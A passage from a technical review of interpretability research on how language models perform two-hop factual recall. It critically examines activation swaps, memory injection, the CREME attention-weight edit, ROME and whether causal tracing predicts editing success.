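| Attention, bridge position, layer 10 | 3% (−1 point) | 0.2% (0) | −0.5 points | −0.50 |

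Measured in percentage points, the attention swap is nearly four times as effective as the feed-forward swap, but after rescaling it is only a fifth more effective. Rescaling also makes a one-point loss on the *Misery* question count as much as a 20-point gain. With other numbers, rescaling could exaggerate attention's lead instead of shrinking it.

### What the figure shows

Swapping attention outputs at the answer position in layers 18 and 19 has the largest average effect. Li and colleagues report these layers for LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and OpenAlpaca-3B, which has 26, together. Layer 18 is a little past the middle of LLaMA-2-7B but more than two thirds of the way through OpenAlpaca-3B.

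They point out that these layers fall within layers 15–20, the band where erasing the bridge entity's name had an effect. But six layers around layer 18 also cover roughly layers 15 to 20, so the agreement is between two broad bands, and the swaps in the figure cannot single out layers 18 and 19.

The figure also has rows for feed-forward outputs at the answer position and for both kinds of output at the bridge position. Their peaks are lower, but the paper gives no values for them, so it is unclear how far they fall below the peak for attention outputs at the answer position. It is also unclear from the paper whether all the rows were rescaled together. If each row was rescaled separately, their peaks are not comparable.

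A weak effect at the bridge position would be easy to misread. When the experiment copies six layers of output from "King" to the end of the title, the residual stream there still contains the embedding of the title's last token and everything the other layers have added. The later layers therefore receive a mixture of *Misery* and King, which may be of little use to them even if a successful run depends heavily on this position.

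Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, avoided this problem by copying the whole hidden state. They tested the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B-it on prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Texas is the bridge entity, "Dallas" is at the bridge position and the answer is Austin. They took hidden states from the same question about Oakland, whose answer is Sacramento, and copied them into the Dallas run one at a time. Copying the state at the city's name changed the answer only up to layer 24, while copying the state at the last token changed it only from layer 25.

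So until layer 24 the answer depends mainly on Gemma's hidden state at the bridge position, and after that it depends on the hidden state at the answer position. Each hidden state combines the outputs of all the layers below it, so this result does not show how much attention and feed-forward layers each contribute. But it does show that the bridge position can matter through more than two thirds of the network, which swapping module outputs could easily fail to detect.

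### King or the United States?

Li and colleagues conclude that the attention modules they located play an important role in "properly accumulating and leveraging" the bridge entity. However, they measured the probability of the final answer. The copied attention output might contain King's name, which later layers would use to recall his nationality, or it might contain the nationality itself, in which case the swap gives the model the answer directly.

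The second possibility is plausible because, in the one-hop account, attention often extracts the answer itself for the last position. If LLaMA-2-7B does this on the donor prompt, attention outputs from the middle of the donor run may well already contain "United States".

A peak at the end of the prompt also doesn't indicate two-hop reasoning, because attention has its larger effects there in one-hop recall too. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes a similar pattern in Mamba, an architecture that uses selective SSM modules in place of attention. Across 400 single facts, restoring the outputs of these modules in windows of ten layers had a large effect only near the end of the prompt.

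Some evidence suggests that the donor run is further along than the recipient at the same layer. In Gemma-3-4B-it, Zahedi and colleagues found that the answer to a one-hop question about a country's capital stopped depending on the country's token at layer 22, while the answer to a two-hop question stopped depending on the city's token at layer 25. The prompts had different formats, so the three-layer difference is only a rough guide. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a sharper contrast in a small model. On single facts, blocking attention from the relation to the subject greatly reduced accuracy in the lower layers but hardly mattered in the upper layers (6–8). On two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first in the lower layers had almost no effect. A swap between matching layers may therefore insert a result that the two-hop run would reach only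 later, if at all.

Some evidence also supports the other possibility. In the logit lens, King's name peaks at the answer position before his nationality does, even in LLaMA-2-7B's one-hop runs. The erasure experiment also suggests that later layers use the name when it is present. Since the swap covers six layers, it may copy the name from some of them and the nationality from others.

Zahedi and colleagues tested the role of the bridge entity more directly by changing only the part of a hidden state that corresponds to its name. To find that part they used the Jacobian lens. It starts from u_w, the vector that the output matrix uses to score a word w, and translates it back to layer l with a matrix J_l, which records how small changes at that layer affect the output on average. The resulting vector J_lᵀ u_w, scaled to unit length, is the word's direction d_w. To replace an old word o with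 a new word n in hidden state h, they computed

h' = h − (h · d_o) d_o + s |h · d_o| d_n

The second term removes the old word, and the third adds the new one with strength s, which was 4 in this test.

Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" made the model answer Sacramento. Across 40 such pairs of American questions, the edit produced the new state's capital in 92% of cases at the best layer, compared with 98% for questions about cities and countries elsewhere in the world. Replacing the city's name instead worked less often (65% and 85%, respectively), which suggests that the model relies on the state or country it has recalled. In the world questions, the capital often became readable at the last token no later than the country, as one would expect if the model linked city and capital directly. A direct link would not easily explain the 98% success rate, although such a strong edit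 may force the model onto a route it would not normally take.

The same edit at the last token produced the new capital in at most 8% of the American pairs and 22% of the world pairs. On the Dallas question, the model answered "California", so the edit affected the output but did not lead the model to recall the state's capital. Zahedi and colleagues infer that Gemma works out the capital using the state at the city's name, not the copy at the last token. If LLaMA-2-7B did the same, useful attention outputs at the answer position would contain the answer, or something close to it, and not just the bridge entity.

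That conclusion depends on the Jacobian lens, which gives each word a single average direction, and Gemma may represent the state at the last token in some other way. The erasure results from LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-J are also evidence against the conclusion, but they do not show how much the name matters. Both findings could be true if later layers only occasionally use the name at this position.

The copied output may also help without containing either King or his nationality. For the question that LLaMA-2-7B answered with "France" instead of Emmanuel Macron, the donor was "The head of state of France is". This prompt mentions only one relation, so its attention output may only steer the model towards politicians. The swap also removes the original output, which might have been pushing the model towards "France".

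Other donors would help separate these explanations. "The nationality of Ernest Hemingway is" has the same relation and answer as the King prompt. If its attention outputs repaired the *Misery* question equally well, the repair would not depend on King's identity. A prompt about Haruki Murakami's nationality would test the same relation with a different answer. Copying from "The wife of Stephen King is" would show whether the output contains King in a form that later layers can combine with "nationality", or only his wife's name.

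Measuring how each swap changes the bridge entity's probability would also help. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) scores the bridge entity and the answer separately, at the level of attention heads. In the module swap, a rise in King's score at the answer position, followed several layers later by a rise in "United States", would support Li and colleagues' interpretation. An immediate rise in "United States" would suggest that the attention output had supplied the answer.

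### Repairing a failure

Even a swap that restored the bridge entity would show only how to repair a failed run. Suppose the feed-forward layers at the bridge position normally recall King but fail to do so for *Misery*. Inserting King, or his nationality, at the answer position might correct the output without changing what those layers produce. The experiment would then give attention at the answer position the highest score, even though the feed-forward layers caused the failure and recall King in successful runs.

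Some of the cases may not even have been failures in the form that the experiment used. Li and colleagues selected the failures using ordinary questions, preceded by eight worked examples, but ran the swaps on sentences to complete. Their code, published by Zhaoyi-Li21 as *Understanding and Patching Compositional Multihop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, counts a question as passed if the model answers any of three wordings correctly, so the model did fail every question wording in the selected cases.

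The sentences give less clear evidence. Li and colleagues built a test set from the same failures for their weight-editing experiment. On the original sentences, unedited LLaMA-2-7B already gave the right answer a higher probability than the recorded wrong answer in 59.5% of cases. The right answer's average probability was only 3.2%, so the model was not necessarily about to give it, but many cases may have been near misses in which a small change was enough.

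A complementary test starts from correct answers and checks which outputs the model needs to produce them. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested both successes and failures in two much larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They asked the same two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and picked out the attention heads that seemed important in all five languages. Each model has 5,120 heads, of which they picked 70 in Llama and 42 in Qwen.

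On questions answered correctly in the four languages other than English, replacing these heads' outputs with average values reduced the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 5 to 8 in Llama and 2 to 3 in Qwen. Doing this to the same number of random heads from the same layers had very little effect. On questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in the other language, doubling the heads' outputs corrected 37–52% of the failures in Llama, depending on the language, and 12–35% in Qwen. Doubling the outputs of random heads corrected about 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen.

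So attention can be important to successful two-hop recall and also offer a way to repair failures. That makes Li and colleagues' conclusion more plausible, but it does not confirm the particular layers they identified. It also does not confirm what the outputs contain, because doubling an output strengthens everything in it, including the answer. The failures are also unusual, since the model could already answer the question in English.

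Before selecting heads, Kim and colleagues ran a test closer to the module swap. For each pair of languages, they copied activations at the answer position from one language's run into the other's, layer by layer, testing attention modules and feed-forward layers separately, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Swapping feed-forward activations had little effect in the early layers, but the effect rose steeply after about layer 60, and the curve was nearly the same for every pair. The attention curves differed more between pairs, mainly in the middle and late layers.

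This variation is weak evidence that attention carries the reasoning signal, though they take it as a reason to look there. A module may have a very similar effect in every language because it does the same essential work in each. Because the donor and recipient share both the bridge entity and the answer, the test also cannot show which of the two an attention module passes on.

### Effects spread over several layers

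Each swap, as formally defined, replaces the output of a single module, so it can miss facts to which many feed-forward layers contribute. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows this problem with single facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one feed-forward layer at a time at the subject's last token produced little or no peak in the middle layers, regardless of the output measure or corruption method. When windows of three or ten layers were patched, adding noise to the subject produced a much more pronounced peak than the other corruption method. Whether feed-forward layers look important can therefore depend on how many layers are patched at once and how the input is corrupted.

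The six-layer windows in the published figure partly address this objection. Each covers nearly a fifth of the layers in LLaMA-2-7B, about the same share as the ten-layer windows Meng and colleagues used in GPT-2 XL. The experiment would have had a fair chance of detecting a feed-forward contribution at the answer position if it were concentrated in six neighbouring layers. It could still miss a contribution spread over more layers, or one that starts at the bridge position and continues at the answer position.

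The score for attention also includes the effects of later layers. Suppose that attention at layer 18 delivers King and the feed-forward layers from 18 to 23 then recall his nationality, "United States". Copying the attention output triggers all of that recall, so attention's score includes the full rise in probability. Copying the output of one feed-forward layer supplies only part of the second fact. Attention could therefore have the largest indirect effect even if the feed-forward layers recalled the nationality.

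There is some evidence for this division of labour in GPT-J. Zhang and colleagues intervened on the feed-forward layers at the answer position and found a clear effect on the answer in layers 17–21, while a control intervention had almost no effect. They conclude that the model uses the bridge entity at this position to retrieve the second fact from deeper feed-forward layers than it uses for a single fact. Layers 17–21 overlap with the ones where Li and colleagues found attention most effective, although GPT-J has 28 layers and the two experiments measure different things.

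*Too Late to Recall* (2025) also found that both types of module matter. It used attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of a swap from gradients, to study factual recall in several language models. In every model tested, the important modules were early attention and feed-forward layers at the tokens naming the entity, and middle-to-late layers of both types at the last tokens. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accept images, the locations were the same when a picture replaced the name. Recognizing someone in a picture and then recalling a fact about them resembles a two-hop question, but the first step relies on vision, so the comparison with the *Misery* prompt is loose.

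Freezing the later feed-forward layers would show how much of the attention effect depends on them. Researchers could copy the donor's attention output at layer 18 into the *Misery* run and, from that layer onwards, fix the feed-forward outputs at the answer position to their values in the original failed run. If "United States" still became more probable, the copied output probably already contained the nationality, or later attention modules supplied it. If the gain disappeared, the repair would depend on the feed-forward layers, most likely because they recall the nationality from King.

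## Can changing an attention module repair a failed two-hop answer?

The module swap affects a single run and doesn't change the model's weights. Li and colleagues then edited the weights of the attention modules the swap had identified, so that the model would answer the failed question without further intervention. This looks like a harder test than the swap, because researchers can try the edited model on prompts not used in the edit. They compared the edit with other methods, including an older, simpler one that adds the name of the bridge entity to the activations by hand.

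### Adding the missing name

In *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) started from the idea that models often fail two-hop prompts because they do not recall the bridge entity in time, although they have learned it. In their example, "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", the bridge entity is the Great Barrier Reef and the answer is Australia. They studied two small models, GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and GPT-2 Large (36 layers).

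To inject a name, they first build a vector B with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entries for the tokens of "The Great Barrier Reef" are 1 and all others are 0. Multiplying B by the transpose of the output matrix W_u gives a vector of the same size as a hidden state, which they add to the output a_l of one attention module:

a_l* = a_l + τ B W_uᵀ

The number τ sets the strength of the injection. The added vector is the sum of the vectors that the model uses to score the name's tokens, so the injection works like a logit lens in reverse. It raises the name's score directly and ignores the order of the words in the name. With τ = 4 at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, "Australia" became 189% more probable.

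They tested injections at every layer and at 15 strengths, using 106 prompt pairs they wrote by hand and 1,000 they generated from templates. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token before the injection, the best layer, and the average relative gain at that layer.

| Model and prompts | One-hop prompt | Two-hop prompt | Best layer | Gain on two-hop prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
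| GPT-2 Small, handwritten | 15.7% | 8.7% | 7 | 45% |
| GPT-2 Large, handwritten | 28% | 15.7% | 14 | 68% |
| GPT-2 Small, generated | 0.07% | 0.086% | 6 | 424% |
| GPT-2 Large, generated | 0.23% | 0.20% | 8 | 204% |

The largest gains are the least impressive, because even five times 0.086% is less than half a percent. GPT-2 Small also did no worse on the generated two-hop prompts than on the one-hop ones, so it had barely learned these facts and there was no specifically two-hop failure to repair. The handwritten prompts are a fairer test, and the gains on them are modest. All four averages exclude prompts whose gain was more than two standard deviations from the mean.

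The effect varies widely between examples. For a prompt about the location of the world's highest peak, injecting "Mount Everest" raised the probability of "Himalayan" from 3.4% to 22.6%. Injecting "Bill Gates" into a prompt about the birthplace of Microsoft's founder raised the probability of "Seattle" only from 1.6% to 2.4%.

As a control, Sakarvadia and colleagues injected common words at the best layers. On the handwritten prompts, this lowered the probability of the answer by 4–10% on average, so the choice of words matters. But on the generated prompts, every kind of common word made the answer more probable in GPT-2 Large, by up to 17.6%. The control also doesn't show how a relevant name helps. Injecting "The Great Barrier Reef" might lead later layers to recall Australia, or the name's output vectors might simply be close to the one for "Australia".

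Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that attention heads, not feed-forward layers, retrieve the facts needed for successful predictions. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) repeats this conclusion. The evidence for it comes from earlier studies and from reading the outputs of individual heads with the logit lens, not from the injection experiment. The injected vector does not depend on what the attention module computes, and the model immediately adds the module's output to the residual stream, so adding the vector directly to the residual stream at that point would have exactly the same effect. The gains show that the model can use an injected name, but not that attention would normally have supplied it.

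### An attention matrix as a memory

Li and colleagues' method, CREME (Correcting Compositional Reasoning via Model Editing), takes the missing information from the model itself. Like the swap, it uses two runs, one on the failed two-hop prompt and one on the one-hop prompt that names King.

The edit changes the last step of an attention module. After the heads compute their weighted sums, the module joins the results into a single vector x and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which is 4,096 by 4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B. With x written as a column, the module's output is Wᵀx.

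A matrix of this kind can serve as a simple memory that maps one vector, the key, to another, the value. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* traces this view of linear transformations to work published in 1972. Li and colleagues use the input to W at the answer position of the two-hop run as the key k, and the output of W at the answer position of the one-hop run as the value v. They want a new matrix Ŵ that maps k to v and otherwise behaves as much like W as possible.

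To define "as much as possible", they collect inputs to W from Wikipedia text and make them the columns of a matrix K. The current outputs are V = WᵀK. The problem is then to

minimize ‖ŴᵀK − V‖², subject to Ŵᵀk = v

Let D be the change to the matrix, so that Ŵ = W + D. Because WᵀK = V, the quantity to minimize reduces to ‖DᵀK‖², which equals trace(DᵀCD) with C = KKᵀ. The constraint becomes Dᵀk = v − Wᵀk. Its right-hand side is the correction, meaning the difference between the output that the prompt should produce and the one that it produces now. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives

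CD = kLᵀ, and therefore D = (C⁻¹k)Lᵀ

for some vector L. Putting this D into the constraint gives L(kᵀC⁻¹k) = v − Wᵀk. The solution is therefore

Ŵ = W + (C⁻¹k)Lᵀ, with L = (v − Wᵀk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Li and colleagues print the update with an extra transpose, as (C⁻¹k)ᵀLᵀ. This is a product of two row vectors, which is undefined for vectors of this length. Without the extra transpose, their formula agrees with the derivation.

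The formula also shows what happens to any other input x:

Ŵᵀx = Wᵀx + s(x)(v − Wᵀk), with s(x) = (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every input receives the same correction, scaled by a number s(x) that measures how much the input resembles k. A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that the original module returns whatever it receives, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The edited matrix has these effects:

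| Input | Output before | s(x) | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the key | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0, 1.4) |

The key now produces the desired value, and the input at right angles to it is unaffected. The third input receives 60% of the correction. This helps if that input comes from a paraphrase of the *Misery* question, because the edit then partly repairs a second prompt. But if it comes from a question about someone else's nationality, the edit pushes the answer towards the United States whether or not that is correct.

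The matrix C reduces such side effects by discounting directions common in ordinary text. Suppose the key is (0.6, 0.8) and the other input is (1, 0). If C is the identity, this input receives 60% of the correction. If Wikipedia inputs have nine times as much energy along the first axis as along the second, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, it receives only about 10%. C protects only along directions that are common in the Wikipedia sample, so it helps little when two questions are similar in a rarer way.

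Li and colleagues put random tokens in front of both prompts and average the resulting keys and values, so that the edit does not depend on one exact context. They also edit six neighbouring layers, the same number as in the published swap.

ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts in a feed-forward layer, uses the same formula but finds the value by gradient descent, searching for a vector that makes the model produce a chosen answer. CREME needs neither this search nor the final answer, but whoever applies it must know that King wrote *Misery*, because the one-hop prompt includes his name.

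### What the edit changed

Li and colleagues tested each edit on four kinds of prompt. In one case, the original prompt was "The capital of the country that Lou Pearlman is a citizen of is", which the model had continued with "United States of America". The paraphrases reword this prompt. Further questions share its first hop but need a different second fact, such as the official language of Pearlman's country. The irrelevant questions concern other people, such as the singer Emma Bunton, and have different answers. On average, each case has between three and four paraphrases, two to three further questions and nine to ten irrelevant ones.

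Their main measure is the relative gain in the probability of an answer:

gain = (P_after − P_before) / P_before

A gain of +17.0 means the answer became 18 times as probable. The table below gives the average gains. For irrelevant questions, the gain is still measured on the original question's answer, so it should be close to zero. The third method in the table, CoT-Patchscopes, comes from the Patchscopes paper by Ghandeharioun and colleagues. It copies the hidden state at the answer position from a later layer to an earlier one (from layer 12 to layer 4 in LLaMA-2-7B). It changes only a single run, not the weights, so Li and colleagues could test it only on the original sentence.

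| Model and method | Original sentence | Paraphrases | Same first hop, different second fact | Irrelevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, probability before | 3.2% | 2.3% | 13.1% | 0.3% |
| CREME | +17.0 | +7.99 | +1.27 | +0.86 |
| Memory injection | +2.21 | +0.30 | +0.32 | +26.72 |
| CoT-Patchscopes | +1.20 | – | – | – |
| OpenAlpaca-3B, probability before | 7.2% | 7.0% | 13.5% | 0.6% |
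| CREME | +43.3 | +23.71 | +3.61 | +1.24 |
| Memory injection | +0.98 | +0.45 | +0.75 | +2.93 |
| CoT-Patchscopes | +0.91 | – | – | – |

CREME beats the other two methods in every column, but an average of ratios doesn't reliably show how many answers it repaired. For example, an edit might raise the probability of the right answer from 0.1% to 10% on one question, a relative change of +99, and lower it from 50% to 40% on another, a relative change of −0.2. The average relative change would be +49.4, even though the average probability fell slightly, from 25.05% to 25%.

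The large gains in the OpenAlpaca-3B result must likewise come from questions on which the answer's probability started close to zero. If every question had gained 43.3 times its original probability, the average would have risen from 7.2% to an impossible 319%. Li and colleagues give this calculation to warn readers against multiplying the two figures. For answers with several tokens, the "probability" is the average of the tokens' probabilities at a single position, so it isn't the chance that the model would write a full answer such as "Washington, D.C."

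A second measure avoids the ratios by counting how often the right answer is more probable than the model's original wrong answer.

| Model and method | Original sentence | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, unedited | 59.5% | 35.7% |
| Memory injection | 63.0% | 40.3% |
| CREME | 87.5% | 52.9% |
| OpenAlpaca-3B, unedited | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Memory injection | 58.7% | 43.8% |
| CREME | 95.3% | 70.5% |

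The unedited models already score well above 0% on the original sentences, probably because Li and colleagues selected the failures using questions but edited and tested the models using incomplete sentences. CREME raised LLaMA-2-7B's score on these sentences from 59.5% to 87.5%, closing about 69% of the gap to 100%. On the paraphrases, many of which are questions, it closed about 27% of the gap in LLaMA-2-7B and 49% in OpenAlpaca-3B.

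The right answer can also rank above one recorded wrong answer and still rank below another. Plain accuracy is therefore the clearest measure, and Li and colleagues report it for LLaMA-2-7B. CREME raised accuracy from 6.3% to 18.3% on paraphrases and from 29.9% to 38.3% on other questions with the same first hop. This improvement came from a single pair of prompts, but the model still answered more than four out of five paraphrases incorrectly.

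The gain on the original sentence adds little to the evidence from the swap. The condition Ŵᵀk = v forces the edited module to produce, at the answer position, the output it produced in the one-hop run, which is the same output that the swap inserts directly. The match isn't exact, because Li and colleagues averaged keys and values over several contexts, and a change in the weights affects every position in the prompt. The paraphrases and the questions with a different second fact test something new.

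Editing an attention module does not always produce a change that generalizes to paraphrases. Meng and colleagues tried to insert new facts into GPT-2 XL by fine-tuning the query, key and value weights of all the heads in layer 33. The edited model repeated the new claim, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, on the original prompt. It failed on paraphrases and other prompts, and once wrote that the tower is right across from the Eiffel Tower. ROME, applied to a feed-forward layer, did generalize. These results are only loosely comparable to CREME's, because CREME changes a different attention matrix and the model already stores the facts it has to combine, while Meng and colleagues were trying to insert a false one.

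### How fair are the comparisons?

Memory injection does badly in LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B partly because, in the most common type of error, the model stops at the bridge entity, as when it names Pearlman's country instead of the capital. Injecting the bridge entity then strengthens the wrong answer, wherever the injection takes place. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that memory injection made the original wrong answers more probable, whereas CREME left them about as probable as before.

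The layers where memory injection worked best also fit poorly with the idea that the middle layers are decisive. Li and colleagues tried every layer and ten strengths, and settled on layer 3 in LLaMA-2-7B and the last layer, 26, in OpenAlpaca-3B. Neither is in the band from 15 to 20 where erasing the bridge entity had an effect. An injection at layer 3 leaves nearly the whole network to process the name. At layer 26, only one feed-forward layer remains, so the name can hardly trigger further recall and probably acts directly on the output scores. However, a name made from output vectors may well be unsuited to the middle layers, in which case its failure there is little evidence about their role.

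Li and colleagues also compared CREME with ROME on OpenAlpaca-3B. The first two rows give the share of prompts on which the right answer beats the recorded wrong one, and the last two give average relative gains.

| Test | ROME | CREME |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Paraphrases | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Same first hop, different second fact | +1.24 | +3.61 |
| Irrelevant questions | +5.37 | +1.24 |

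This comparison doesn't show that attention is a better place for the repair than a feed-forward layer, because the two methods differ in almost everything else as well. ROME treats the whole phrase "the author of *Misery*" as its subject and ties it to the United States, at the last token of that phrase in layer 5. Nothing in this procedure is meant to make the model recall Stephen King, so there is little reason to expect better answers about where the author was born. CREME edits attention at the answer position, in different layers, using a value from a successful run. A fairer comparison would apply CREME's method to the feed-forward layers, which also end in a matrix whose output in the one-hop run could serve as the value. Li and colleagues do not report such an edit.

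The test on irrelevant questions is also incomplete. It checks whether the answer to the original question becomes more probable elsewhere, such as "Washington, D.C." for a question about Emma Bunton, but not whether the right answers to those other questions become less probable. The two-dimensional example shows that a correction can disturb other outputs in any direction.

### What the inserted vector contains

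For LLaMA-2-7B, the original sentence gains +17.0, while questions with the same first hop and a different second fact gain only +1.27. If v held Stephen King in a form that later layers could use, an edit made with the nationality prompt should also help with "The birthplace of the author of *Misery* is", which needs King just as much. If v held only "United States", the birthplace question should gain almost nothing. Because the gain is small but positive, v seems to consist mostly of the answer, with a little of the bridge entity.

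But the relative gains exaggerate the difference. The questions with a different second fact have less room for relative growth because they start at 13.1%, while the original sentences start at 3.2%. The edit corrected a net 12.8% of the wrong answers on paraphrases and 12.0% of those on questions that need a different second fact. These shares are almost equal, as one would expect if v carried the bridge entity. The comparison is imperfect, though, because all the paraphrases restate questions that the model had failed, while the other questions were not filtered this way and may be easier to correct.

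The key also makes a weak effect harder to interpret. A question with a different second relation produces a different input to W at the answer position, so it receives only the fraction s(x) of the correction. A weak effect may mean that v lacks King, or that v contains King but the correction is applied at a fifth of its intended strength. Reporting s(x) for each prompt, or copying v directly into the runs on the other questions, would distinguish these explanations.

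Li and colleagues describe two cases that support different conclusions. In the first, LLaMA-2-7B gave France as the country of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective invented by the American writer Edgar Allan Poe. After an edit with that sentence, the model also changed its answer about where Dupin's creator died, from Paris to Baltimore, Maryland. Poe died in Baltimore, and the creator's nationality alone would not single out that city, so in this case the edit seems to have supplied the bridge entity, Poe.

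The other case concerns the German musician Sven Väth. Asked for the capital of his country, the model answered "Germany" before the edit and "Berlin" after it. The first answer shows that the model had already found the bridge entity, so failing to find it can't have caused the error. The one-hop run may have supplied either Berlin itself or a more general signal to retrieve a fact about the country. The second possibility fits the model's answer about his country's official language, which changed from "Germany" to "German". CREME may therefore repair different failures in different ways, which an average over all of them would not show.

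### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Li and colleagues applied the edit at layers 5, 10, 19, 23 and 29 and found it far more effective at layer 19 than at the other four. (OpenAlpaca-3B has only 26 layers, so these results must come from LLaMA-2-7B.) They take this to agree with the swap, in which layers 18 and 19 had the largest effect. Researchers in the field tend to regard the location of a behaviour in a network as confirmed if editing that part changes the behaviour.

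Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on single facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used causal tracing on the feed-forward layers to find where each fact had its largest effects. They then applied ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how far it raised the new answer o′ towards certainty:

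rewrite score = (P_edited(o′) − P(o′)) / (1 − P(o′))

Edits did not score higher at layers where tracing finds a large effect, as would be expected if facts are easiest to change where the model stores them. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

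The scores may have left little to explain, since they averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every layer except the last. The 94.7% therefore probably reflects mainly the failure of edits in that final layer. Hase and colleagues partly address this problem with further tests. They reached the same conclusion when they scored the edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and other editing methods. They also changed the task to make it more like tracing. In the closest version, they trained the model to give the true answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing then helped to predict success, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

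They think tracing shows where hidden states carry a fact during a run, which is a different question from where an intervention can best change the output. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added, and write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) suggest how this could happen. A feed-forward layer in GPT-2 models expands its input vector fourfold, so the matrix that shrinks it again discards at least three quarters of the expanded vector's directions. Some of the discarded directions may still distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum, although they don't affect the output. An edit can connect this unused signal to a direction that does affect the output, opening a path through a layer that had played no part in recalling the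 fact. In layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov et al. closely imitated ROME by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the component of that direction that the matrix discards, the rewrite score fell below 0.001.

This explanation does not fully apply to CREME, because the output matrix of an attention module is square and need not discard anything. But a broader version of the worry does apply. The formula for Ŵ has a solution for any value v and any nonzero key k. In the two-dimensional example, the edit succeeded perfectly even though W was the identity matrix and held no facts. The same algebra explains why Li and colleagues could write the repair into layer 19, whether or not that layer already held any facts.

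CREME worked better at layer 19 of LLaMA-2-7B than at the other layers tested, whereas ROME worked at almost every layer of GPT-J. This is probably because ROME searches for a new vector that suits whichever layer it edits, while CREME copies the vector from the one-hop run. At layer 5, the attention output at "is" may not yet contain anything about King's nationality, and by layer 29 the answer may largely be settled. Like the swap, the sweep therefore indicates where a successful run's attention output is enough to change the answer. The sweep includes no layer between 10 and 19.

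*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) suggests that such an advantage can vanish under a better edit. The paper re-examined a method for making Alpaca-7B more truthful. The method selects the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best distinguish true from false answers, then shifts those outputs by a vector computed from the same data. With this shift, the selected heads did far better than random ones, which seemed to confirm the location. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for any given set of heads. Like CREME's update, this edit was a rank-one change to the attention output matrices. With it, editing 16 random heads was often as effective as editing the selected ones, and about as effective as editing all the heads. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five were each enough on their own.

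By this standard, Li and colleagues have run only the first half of the experiment. A vector copied from a one-hop run corresponds to the ready-made shift, and nobody knows whether a trained edit at layer 10, or in a feed-forward layer, would repair the *Misery* question equally well. But truthfulness is a broad tendency that many parts of a model might influence, while a particular fact could be confined to fewer of them. A copied vector also has an advantage over a trained one, because the model itself produced it in an ordinary run, whereas training can create a solution that the model never uses.

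Later work found that the link between causal tracing and editing success varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the effects found by causal tracing and the success of edits rose and fell together across the layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where tracing found little effect. Even the 0.98 correlation is consistent with the findings of Hase and colleagues, because it was calculated from averages for groups of layers, while they asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to choose the layer for editing that fact.

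Findings that point to a single layer are unreliable. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. The results tended to fall in the same region of the model, but not on the same layer. The findings for layers 18 and 19 in LLaMA-2-7B may well be just as imprecise, particularly since the swap and the edit each covered six layers at once.

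*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compares local edits with training the whole model on corrected examples. The task was to correct the behaviour of models acting as agents, in five model families. One set of small weight updates covered only the layers that causal tests had picked out, such as layers 24–31 in a Qwen model, and the other was unrestricted. The unrestricted updates usually worked at least as well, but they damaged other behaviour in all three training runs on Qwen and in one run on another model. The choice of layers may therefore matter more for avoiding side effects than for making the correction work.

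## Which attention heads carry the intermediate fact?

The output of an attention module is the sum of what its heads write. A module in LLaMA-2-7B has 32 heads, so the six-layer swap by Li and colleagues replaced the outputs of 192 heads at once. One of them might carry King from the end of the title to the answer position, while others track the grammar, copy the word "nationality" or work against the right answer. An experiment on the whole module measures only the combined effect of its heads. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) reports two heads with opposing effects in layer 39 of Qwen3.6-27B. Replacing the output of one head with its output on a different passage moved a readout of the hidden state towards the language of that passage. Doing the same to the next head moved the readout the other way, about twice as far.

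At position t, head h writes

o_h(t) = Σ_j α_h(t, j) W_O^h v_h(j)

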